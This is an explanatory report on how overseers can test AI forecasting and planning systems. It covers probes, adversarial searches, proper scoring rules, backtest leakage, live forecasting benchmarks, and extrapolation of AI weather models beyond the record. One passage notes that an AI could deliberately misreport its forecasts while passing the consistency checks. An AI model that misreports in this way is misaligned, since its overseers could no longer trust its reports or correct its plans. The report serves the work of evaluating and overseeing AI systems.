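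A network can score poorly and still have learned something useful from its original training. In Othello, a transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. But when the team fine-tuned both to judge which player had more tiles, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The evaluator also has to supply the candidate model, so the probe can't reveal a state that nobody thought of. The team gave three leading language models of 2025 a small version of the force task, and most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces, and current models are far stronger.

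For the reservoir, an evaluator could fine-tune the AI on a few measurements of flow over the spillway. If its predictions for other nights varied with the water level, that would support the model. If they varied with the calendar date instead, that would reveal a defect that a test on ordinary nights might miss.

### Searching for sequences that break the model

Ordinary tests sample typical situations. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead deliberately searched for failures in networks trained to continue chess games. Chess has exact rules, so a tester can check any prediction against them. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence of moves.

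The researchers trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had an attacker play White against each network. The attacker made only legal moves, and on each turn chose the move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. They ran the attack from 1,000 openings taken from each network's training games.

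None of the networks was sound. The attacker forced an illegal move at least 97% of the time against networks trained on random games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed only about 39% of the time, but this rose to 86% when play began with 60 random legal moves, so its lower failure rate had depended on staying close to familiar positions. An attacker that moved at random succeeded only 11% of the time against the same network from familiar openings, so a tester who tried only that attack would have greatly underestimated the problem.

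A tester can't list every way a reservoir might behave, but some constraints always hold, such as that the change in stored water equals inflow minus outflow. The tester can search for sequences of rainfall and gate settings that make the AI's forecasts violate this balance. Finding no violation is only weak evidence for the model, because the search may have missed one and because a forecast can satisfy the balance and still be inaccurate.

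### Reading internal states

Researchers with access to the network's internals can look for the world model there, usually with a linear probe. They record the network's internal activity as a long list of numbers and train a weighted sum of those numbers to predict some fact, such as which piece is on a given square of a game board. If the probe predicts the fact correctly on new examples, the information is present in the network.

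A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. For example, the last layer of a flood-forecasting network might hold two numbers, one that determines the forecast and another that happens to track how wet the soil is upstream. A probe could read soil wetness perfectly from the second number, but changing that number wouldn't change the forecast. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of numbers per layer, so they can easily carry information from the input that has no effect on the output. Vafa and colleagues add that when researchers can decode several different descriptions of the state, an ordinary probe can't show which of them the network relies on.

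Balogh and Jelasity found signs of this in their chess networks. They trained linear probes to read the contents of all 64 squares, then calculated how the last layer would have to change to improve the probe's board and how it would have to change to improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost perpendicular, as expected for unrelated tasks. They also ran an attack designed to confuse the probe. For the networks trained on the largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the probe's board, so in most cases the network predicted a move that the decoded board was accurate enough to rule out.

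These probes read only the last layer, so an earlier layer might still have used the board. Other researchers have argued that the boards they decoded from Othello networks do affect the moves. To test a particular system, researchers can change the internal values that the probe reads as wet soil until it reads dry soil, then check whether the forecast and the plan change accordingly. A clear change is good evidence that the system uses the information. No change is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same fact in several places.

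*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods on language models that moved through grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Editing the models' internal activity gave only limited control over their next action, but inserting a passage of written reasoning from another decision changed what they did.

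### Comparing stated forecasts with choices

An AI might say that the risk of an overflow is 2% but base its plan on a different estimate. This can happen without deceit, because later training can distort the probabilities a model states without changing whatever drives its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this gap in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a language model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

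The first test checks whether the AI's decisions reveal anything about the outcome that its stated probabilities don't. Suppose an AI gives a 2% risk of overflow for each of 200 past nights but releases water on 50 of them, and most of the overflows happened on those 50. Its decisions must have used information that its forecasts left out. The second test checks whether the AI's choices shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises. Neither test requires the evaluator to know how the model weighs one kind of mistake against another.

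Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four models on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations failed the first test, though most failed by a small margin. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 5% or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination clearly failed the second test.

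More recent evidence suggests that the gap narrows as models improve. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all the answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the question was a bet.

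Both studies used one-off decisions. A plan with hundreds of steps may depend on many estimates that nobody has asked about, so the results are only a rough guide to planning. Smolin and Wilder also found, in two models, that about half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. A forecast from a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one behind the plan. But if the model gives both in the same conversation, stating the forecast may influence the plan.

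One way round this may be to branch the conversation, as Smolin and Wilder do. The overseer lets the AI reason about the situation, stops it before it commits to a forecast or a plan, and makes copies of the conversation. The overseer then asks one copy for the probability of overflow after holding and after releasing, and asks another for the plan. Repeating this several times shows how much the answers vary by chance.

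In further copies, the overseer can vary the value of the water, which changes the limit on the risk of holding. If the AI begins to hold the water once that limit passes 2%, its choices fit its stated forecast. If it waits until the limit passes 5%, either it treats an overflow as more likely than it states or it is more cautious than the costs in the record justify. The choice between one overflow and 110 storms without any helps separate these explanations, because success is worth the same either way and caution about losses shouldn't affect the answer. The overseer can also tell the AI to assume a 5% risk. If it still plans to hold the water at the original costs, the plan doesn't depend on the forecast as it should.

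An AI could pass all these checks and still be deliberately misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge of their own tests. When the AI's stated forecast differs from the probability implied by its choices, the overseer should record both before the outcome is known and test each. A good record for the stated forecast would give little reason to trust a plan that relied on the implied probability.

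## Scoring predictions on outcomes the model has not seen

Once a prediction is on record, the overseer can compare it with an outcome that played no part in building or tuning the model. This is an out-of-sample test, and the cleanest kind uses events that haven't happened yet. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the system, including the trained network, its instructions and any search tools it uses, because a change to any of them can change the forecasts.
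2. Register the predictions with a date, and name the data source that will settle each one.
3. Choose baselines, which are simple forecasts that a useful model ought to beat.
4. Wait for the outcomes.
5. Score every registered prediction, including the embarrassing ones.

Forecasting contests often relax the first step. In the FutureEval tournaments, the forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasters, or bots, with people. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, entrants in the spring 2026 round could update their bots during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots fixed. An updated bot's final score therefore combines results from several versions. This is fine for a contest, but an overseer needs a score for the version that will make the plan.

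This kind of test covers only the actions people take. On nights when the operators release water, nobody learns whether the reservoir would have overflowed if they had held it back. If they hold water back only on nights that look safe, the record will contain little evidence about what happens when they do so on dangerous ones.

### The Brier score

The usual score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 2% forecast of overflow on a given night scores 0.0004 if no overflow occurs and 0.9604 if one does.

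The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the true probability is p, the average score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. Some natural-looking scores, such as the absolute error |f − y|, lack this property. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% gets the best average score by stating 0%, which rewards hiding small risks.

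A Brier score means little without a baseline. The table compares three invented sets of forecasts for the 400 stormy nights on which operators held the water. The reservoir overflowed on 8 of those nights. The third set gives a 10% risk on 60 nights, which include 6 of the overflows, and 0.6% on the rest. The last column shows the expected cost if the operators hold the water whenever the forecast is below the 3.1% limit and release it otherwise.

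| Forecast | Average Brier score | Cost over 400 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% every night | 0.0200 | $8.0 million |
| 2% every night | 0.0196 | $8.0 million |
| 10% on 60 nights, 0.6% on 340 | 0.0185 | $3.9 million |

All three scores look excellent next to the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, even though the first forecaster always says there is no risk. The third forecast's score is only 6% better than the second's, but it halves the cost because it identifies the nights when the operators should act differently. The overseer should therefore calculate the cost of acting on the forecasts as well as their score.

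Telling a good model from a bad one also takes a long time when the event is rare. If the true risk were 5% every night, a model that predicted 5% would beat one that predicted 2% by an average of 0.0009 per night. That gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 850 nights. The peak water level is more informative because the overseer can measure it after every storm.

### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

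The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as a water level. For any level x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the peak will be at or below x. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where y is the observed peak and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives equal chances to peaks of 94%, 96% and 98% full, and the water peaks at 97%. The calculation has three parts:

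- From 94 to 96, F is 1/3 and should be 0, which adds (1/3)² × 2 = 0.22.
- From 96 to 97, F is 2/3 and should be 0, which adds (2/3)² × 1 = 0.44.
- From 97 to 98, F is 2/3 and should be 1, which adds (1/3)² × 1 = 0.11.

The total is 0.78 percentage points. A vaguer forecast that gave equal chances to 90%, 95% and 100% would score 1.78. When a model predicts a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a prediction of 96% would score 1. An overseer can therefore use the CRPS to compare a model that gives probabilities with one that doesn't.

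### Why a hindcast is weaker evidence

A hindcast is a model's reconstruction of a past period, which is then compared with what happened. The comparison can be made immediately, but the developers may have tuned the model on the same period.

Trying many versions has the same effect as tuning, even if nobody adjusts a parameter. Suppose an engineer builds 20 worthless models, each of which marks half of the 400 nights as dangerous at random. Each model has a 3.5% chance of marking at least 7 of the 8 nights with an overflow, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 51%. If the engineer reports only the best model, its hindcast will look impressive, though it will predict the next storm no better than a coin flip. Developers of learned models may compare hundreds of versions, so the overseer should ask how many they tried and which data they used to choose among them.

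Hindcasts still help rule out models, because a model that can't reproduce the past even after tuning has a serious problem. They are better evidence if the developers set the test period aside before they began. For slow processes, there may be little other evidence.

### Separating a wrong model from wrong inputs

Climate science has some of the longest-running predictions that we can now score. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with measurements from the years after publication. They did this because climate modellers don't always keep their hindcasts separate from tuning. The main analysis covered 17 projections and left out the one from 2007, because ten years of data were too few to draw useful conclusions.

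The team counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed on warming over time. But a temperature projection can fail either because the model has the physics wrong or because the modellers assumed the wrong future emissions, which depend on politics and economics.

To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause, in watts per square metre. They calculated

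implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result estimates how much the world would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is Scenario B from a 1988 NASA model, which the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues called perhaps the most plausible of their three scenarios. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the model warmed roughly 20% too much for a given forcing, an error within the uncertainty of the observations.

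In the same comparison, a projection that J. M. Mitchell published in 1970 matched the observed temperatures almost perfectly but failed when judged on warming per unit of forcing. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the model was too sensitive and its assumed forcing was too low, so the two errors cancelled out.

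Fourteen out of 17 is good evidence that even early models captured the main cause of global warming, but that success rate doesn't carry over to other models. Three of the projections came from the same 1988 model, and all 17 were tested against the same stretch of climate history. Wide uncertainty also makes a projection more likely to count as consistent. The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, and Hausfather and colleagues found that it fails for a 1988 scenario in which forcing stops growing after 2000. They also tested only the global average temperature, which is weak evidence of how well a model predicts rainfall in a particular valley.

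An overseer can separate the two kinds of error in an AI's plan in the same way. Suppose the AI expects 60 mm of rain and predicts that the reservoir will rise by 6 percentage points. If 90 mm falls and the water rises by 9 points, the model predicted the reservoir's response correctly but not the rainfall. If 90 mm falls and the water rises by 6 points, the prediction was correct only because two errors cancelled out. To allow this check, the AI should register predictions for several amounts of rain before the storm, or the overseer should keep a frozen copy of the model to rerun with the measured rainfall.

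Climate modellers present a range of emissions scenarios and don't claim to know which one will happen, but a planner that recommends holding the water tonight is responsible for the rain forecast behind that recommendation. An error in the forecast can cause as bad a flood as an error elsewhere in the model. Separate scores help the overseer find what to repair, but whether to trust the plan depends on the combined error.

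### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemic forecasters can check their predictions against outcomes much sooner than climate modellers, who wait decades. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in April 2020 with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave forecasters that check every week. By May 2022 the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

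*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub's rules closely match the five steps. Teams submitted forecasts by a weekly deadline in a standard format of 23 quantiles (the levels that the forecaster expects deaths to stay below with probabilities from 1% to 99%). The Hub announced in advance which data would settle the forecasts. A team with several versions of its model had to name its official entry beforehand, so it couldn't choose the most accurate version later. About 6% of submissions arrived or changed more than a day late, and the evaluators accepted them after the teams attested that they were correcting mistakes without using newer data.

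The baseline predicted that deaths would stay at the latest week's number, with a margin based on past weekly changes. Cramer and colleagues scored all the forecasts with the weighted interval score, a proper score that approximates the CRPS from a limited set of quantiles. It adds the width of each prediction interval to a penalty if the outcome falls outside the interval. If a model gives a 50% chance that deaths will fall between 40 and 60, and there are 30 deaths, that interval scores 20 for its width plus a penalty of 40.

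The baseline model repeated last week's number as its prediction. Of the 27 other models that submitted often enough to judge, 18 had less error on average than the baseline. The other nine, though built by teams of specialists, did no better than the baseline.

Most models also gave prediction intervals that were too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but only two models came within five percentage points of that. Three models' intervals contained the outcome less than 35% of the time. An official who planned hospital capacity around the top of one of those intervals would often have run out of beds.

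Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week figure. Yet more models beat the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11). Deaths usually change little in a week, so a baseline that repeats last week's number is hard to beat. Over a month that baseline gets much worse, so it is easier for a model to beat even though the model's own forecasts are also less accurate.

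The models did worst when the trend changed quickly. They tended to predict too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. A warning would have been most useful in these weeks, so an average score over the whole period overstates how well the models would have worked as a warning. But scoring only the turning points would favour a model that predicts a new wave every week, so the overseer should report both scores.

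The Hub also combined the submissions into an ensemble forecast, which from July 2020 was the median of the members' forecasts at each quantile. It had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location. It was rarely the best forecast for a particular week and state, but it was in the top half more than 75% of the time. This reliability was more useful than an occasional best forecast to an official who couldn't know in advance which model would be right. The ensemble also erred at turning points, because a median can't correct a mistake that most members share.

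A company that uses an AI for frequent, similar decisions could copy the Hub's procedure almost exactly. It would work less well for a one-off plan. The evaluators had more than half a million predictions to score, spread over 50 states and 79 weeks. Even those weren't independent, because a new variant affected many states at once. People can also change their behaviour in response to an epidemic forecast, for example by staying at home after a grim one. An AI's plan is meant to change events, so the overseer has to record what people did before scoring the prediction.

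### How answers leak into backtests

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers of language-model forecasters often use backtests. They ask the model to forecast an event as if it were an earlier date, then compare the forecast with the known result. A backtest is similar to a hindcast, with the added problem that the result may be in the model's training data.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about an outcome is no substitute for testing it on outcomes it has not seen. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 9 models on 477 questions and found a 52% performance gap between models told to ignore knowledge from after a cutoff date and models that lacked that knowledge. The gap remained even when the models' written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, so reading the reasoning is not a reliable check.

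Answers can leak in other ways too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, described several:

- **The choice of questions.** In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes.
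- **Search results.** A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about US politics, an association that became strong only after the events of January 2021. Some pages also carry the wrong date.
- **Training cutoffs.** The date after which a model supposedly knows nothing is a guideline, and later training may add newer information. The model's release date is a safer limit.

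Paleka and colleagues found that the way researchers selected questions revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

Even partial knowledge of the answer can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, modelled a leak as a shift in the forecast towards the actual outcome. If the forecast without the leak is h and the outcome is y, the forecast with it is (1 − w)h + wy, where w is the strength of the leak. The error is multiplied by (1 − w), and the Brier score, which is the squared error, by (1 − w)². Suppose that, without a leak, an AI would have given a 20% chance of a flood that did happen. A leak of strength 0.5 moves its forecast to 60% and improves its Brier score from 0.64 to 0.16, which is three quarters of the possible gain. The gain is largest for events that were surprising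 and well covered in the training data, as major disasters often are.

The standard check for leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treats a better score on the earlier events as a sign of a leak. Zhang and Stadie showed that this difference can also arise because a model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, where no leak was possible, and compared scores on the earlier and later events. Four of the five models still appeared to have leaks. Zhang and Stadie also proved that no amount of backtest data can separate the two explanations without an outside reference.

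Researchers have proposed two references for detecting leaked answers. The first is the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get later, so a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests a leak. The second is another model that can't have seen the answers but whose knowledge fades in a similar way. Using these methods, the researchers found clear signs of a leak at the cutoff in one frontier model, and no significant leak in five others that would have looked suspicious under the simple check. A backtest can therefore still be useful, although these methods may miss small leaks.

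For the reservoir, private gauge readings that never appeared online would make a better backtest than famous floods. Tonight's storm would be better still.

### What live tests of AI forecasters show

Live benchmarks avoid most of these problems. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions that have no known answer when forecasters submit their predictions. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. The benchmark compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy.

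AI systems have improved quickly on ForecastBench. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still ahead. The best language model in the sample had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time.

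For that comparison, the institute relies on superforecasters' predictions it last collected in 2024, which it adjusts statistically to make them comparable with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same limitation.

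FutureEval doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals and bots answer the same new questions. Its results also show that the best AI systems now forecast questions of this kind about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a negligible 0.26 points per question on average. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

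An overseer also needs to know what the AI adds to the information already available. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, and a system can do well by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared entrants with the prices they had received. As of August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants. This makes the results for market questions somewhat less impressive. It matters less for a plan about a particular reservoir or power grid, because no market exists to copy.

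Rankings can also distort forecasts. A proper score encourages forecasters to be honest if they want the best average score, but some entrants care only about coming first. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an election is a coin toss, picks a winner, and bases every other forecast on that guess. Half the time, this produces an excellent score. An overseer who selects the top system from a large field may therefore choose one that gambled and got lucky, and should test it again on new questions.

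### From short questions to long plans

Most of this evidence comes from forecasts of the near future. Systems can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after they submit, and on its preliminary one after about 10. The questions can also have little to do with serious decisions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that live benchmarks have included questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings.

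Some errors are too small to notice over a short period. Suppose a reservoir model underestimates the daily inflow by 0.1% of the reservoir's capacity. After three days, its forecast of the stored water is wrong by 0.3 percentage points, which the gauge may not register. After 90 days it is wrong by 9 points, enough that a plan that looked safe could cause a flood. But long forecasts provide fewer tests. Ten years of records contain about 1,200 separate three-day periods but only 40 separate 90-day ones.

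Nobody has yet scored AI systems on many long-range questions, and there is little evidence from human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. Three years later, its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions, and the two groups did about equally well on them. It will take decades to learn whether the people who did best on those questions were also right about the rest of the century.

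The type of question matters too, because a plan depends on what would happen if someone took a certain action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but had no current measurement. He also reports that good forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly been too cautious about AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did so within months. One surprise proves little, but Alexander describes the same kind of error every year, so a good average record across many subjects can hide a consistent bias in one of them.

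A model can sometimes make good long-term predictions without making good short-term ones, though. The climate models of the 1970s could not have predicted the next year's weather, yet most of them were about right on the warming of the following decades because they included what became its main cause. An overseer with only short-term scores therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the model includes whatever will most affect the outcome over the length of the plan. The overseer can also ask the AI to register intermediate predictions, such as the water level after 3, 10 and 30 days of a 90-day plan. If the error grows faster than the AI predicted, people can stop the plan before it reaches the stage that nobody could test.

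## Testing beyond the range of past data

An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that are new to the model, but the conditions that produced them may be familiar. High-stakes plans often depend on unfamiliar conditions, such as a storm twice as heavy as any in the reservoir's records. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. A planner can cause such a shift itself by choosing actions that lead to unfamiliar states, which requires separate tests. This section covers shifts caused by changes in the world.

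### Creating unfamiliar conditions from existing data

Engineers can't test a model on a storm that has never happened, but they can set up a similar test by withholding some of their data from training. They can withhold the most extreme cases, for example by training the reservoir model on storms of up to 60 mm and testing it on heavier ones. They can also withhold a whole regime, such as every winter storm, when frozen ground sends more of the rain into the reservoir. Or they can withhold a whole period, training on the 1980s and testing on the 2020s, after new roads and roofs have changed how fast water runs off the hills. A random split doesn't work for this purpose, because it can put one hour of a storm in the training data and the next hour in the test data, so the test contains almost nothing new.

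These tests need a version of the model that wasn't trained on the held-out cases, but an overseer who buys a finished system usually can't retrain it. The overseer can ask the developer to retrain it without those cases, or test it on unfamiliar conditions that arose after training ended.

Errors may rise under new conditions because the model doesn't know them, or because they are harder for any model to predict. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, separated these causes with a ratio:

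relative error = (error on B after training on A) / (error on B after training on B).

Suppose a model trained on summer storms predicts winter peaks with an average error of 6 percentage points, and the same kind of model trained on other winter storms has an error of 4 points. The relative error is 1.5, so unfamiliarity adds 50% to the error. If the summer model's error on summer storms is 2 points, comparing 6 with 2 would overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because part of the difference arises from winter being harder to predict.

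The team also measured how far apart two sets of conditions are, using the energy distance:

D(A, B) = 2E|a − b| − E|a − a′| − E|b − b′|,

where a and a′ are random cases from A, b and b′ are random cases from B, and E means the average. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. If summer storms bring 20 or 30 mm with equal chance and winter storms bring 50 or 60 mm, it is 2 × 30 − 5 − 5 = 50.

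Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied both measures to networks that stand in for small-scale processes, such as clouds, inside a climate model. They trained 336 networks of seven designs, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Relative error rose with distance in every region and for every design. Some outputs did not follow this pattern, partly because a distance calculated over all the variables can hide a change in the one that matters.

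An overseer can draw the same graph of relative error against distance for a plan and mark where the plan lies. If the plan is farther out than any of the tests, the graph shows that nobody has tested the model at that distance, but it can't give the plan's error.

The team tested whether networks that perform better in a new season also perform better in a changed climate. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall, once using the cooler season and testing on the warmer one, and once using 1979–1988 and testing on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better in the new season also tended to perform better in the later period. The relationship was unreliable where the climate had shifted too little to separate good networks from bad ones. This was only one prediction task, but it suggests that testing models on a shift in existing data may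 help engineers rank them for a shift they can't test.

The model that is most accurate under familiar conditions may not be the safest choice under others. When the researchers predicted sunlight and heat radiation at the ground, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters was less accurate than the networks in the season that all the models had learned from. However, the formula lost the least accuracy between seasons.

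### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is the best-documented test of AI under unprecedented conditions, because weather records are broken somewhere every year. Conventional forecasting models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which also apply to record-breaking weather. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, so there is good reason to doubt their forecasts when conditions go beyond past records.

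*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the first global study of the question, published by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in 2026. Zhang's team compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They looked at cases after 2017 that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The team concluded that such models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

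The replies mostly accept these measurements but dispute the conclusion. All three AI models were deterministic, meaning they gave a single number for each place and time. A model that learns by minimising squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so it rarely predicts a record.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a city's heat record is 40 °C. On each of 100 days, the temperature has a 90% chance of peaking at 38 °C and a 10% chance of peaking at 42 °C, and nobody can know more than that in advance. One forecaster predicts the true average, 38.4 °C, every day. Another predicts 42 °C every day. The temperature passes 40 °C on 10 of the days.

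| Forecast every day | Mean squared error on the 10 record days | Mean squared error on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 38.4 °C | 12.96 | 1.44 |
| 42 °C | 0 | 14.4 |

The alarmist has no error on the record days, but over all the days the alarmist's error is ten times the honest forecaster's. Scoring only the events that happened rewards exaggeration because it ignores false alarms, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. The honest forecaster never predicts a record, and would miss a 44 °C day by more than a 42 °C day. Even an ideal forecast of the average would underpredict records, and by more the further they exceed the old one, so this pattern doesn't by itself prove that a model can't extrapolate.

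In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang (who led the original study) and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts. They compared HRES with three AI models on records broken over land in 2022. The table gives their results for heat, pooled over forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
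|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records and raised the most false alarms. When the researchers scored only cases in which a record was broken, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, it came last at longer lead times. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C receives a penalty of 3 points, and a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C receives a penalty of 1. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming extremes, and that the models differed mainly in how readily they predicted them.

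Neither score would suit the reservoir, where a missed overflow costs about 33 times as much as a needless release. An overseer should weight the two errors in proportion to their costs.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to correct each model's tendency to exaggerate or understate before scoring it. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the same statistical method to convert each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the method used outcomes from the test period, so it measures how informative the forecasts could have been after an ideal correction, which no user would have had at the time.

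### Probabilistic AI forecasts of records

Newer AI systems avoid much of the problem because they produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, as forecasting centres have long done with physics-based models. Two replies from October 2026 tested these systems against ECMWF's ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with it on temperature and wind over land in 2022, from 2 to 10 days ahead. They defined records by month, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2021, then raised the threshold beyond the record in steps of one standard deviation of the local yearly extremes. If a town's hottest July reading has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and the record is 40 °C, two steps beyond the record is 43 °C. Their main score was a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. The score also includes days without a record, so a forecaster can't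 gain by exaggerating.

For heat, the AI ensembles' two-day forecasts scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's at the record and 55% to 62% better two steps beyond it. Their ten-day forecasts scored 2% to 10% better at the record and 26% to 46% better two steps beyond it. For cold at the record, the AI ensembles scored 34% to 41% better two days ahead and 9% to 17% better ten days ahead, though one system's ten-day forecasts scored slightly worse than the physics ensemble's on the most extreme cold records.

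The AI systems did less well on wind. In two-day forecasts, three of the four were 16% to 19% better at the record, but the fourth, a deliberately small model called GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts, at two steps beyond the record, only one of the four was still better.

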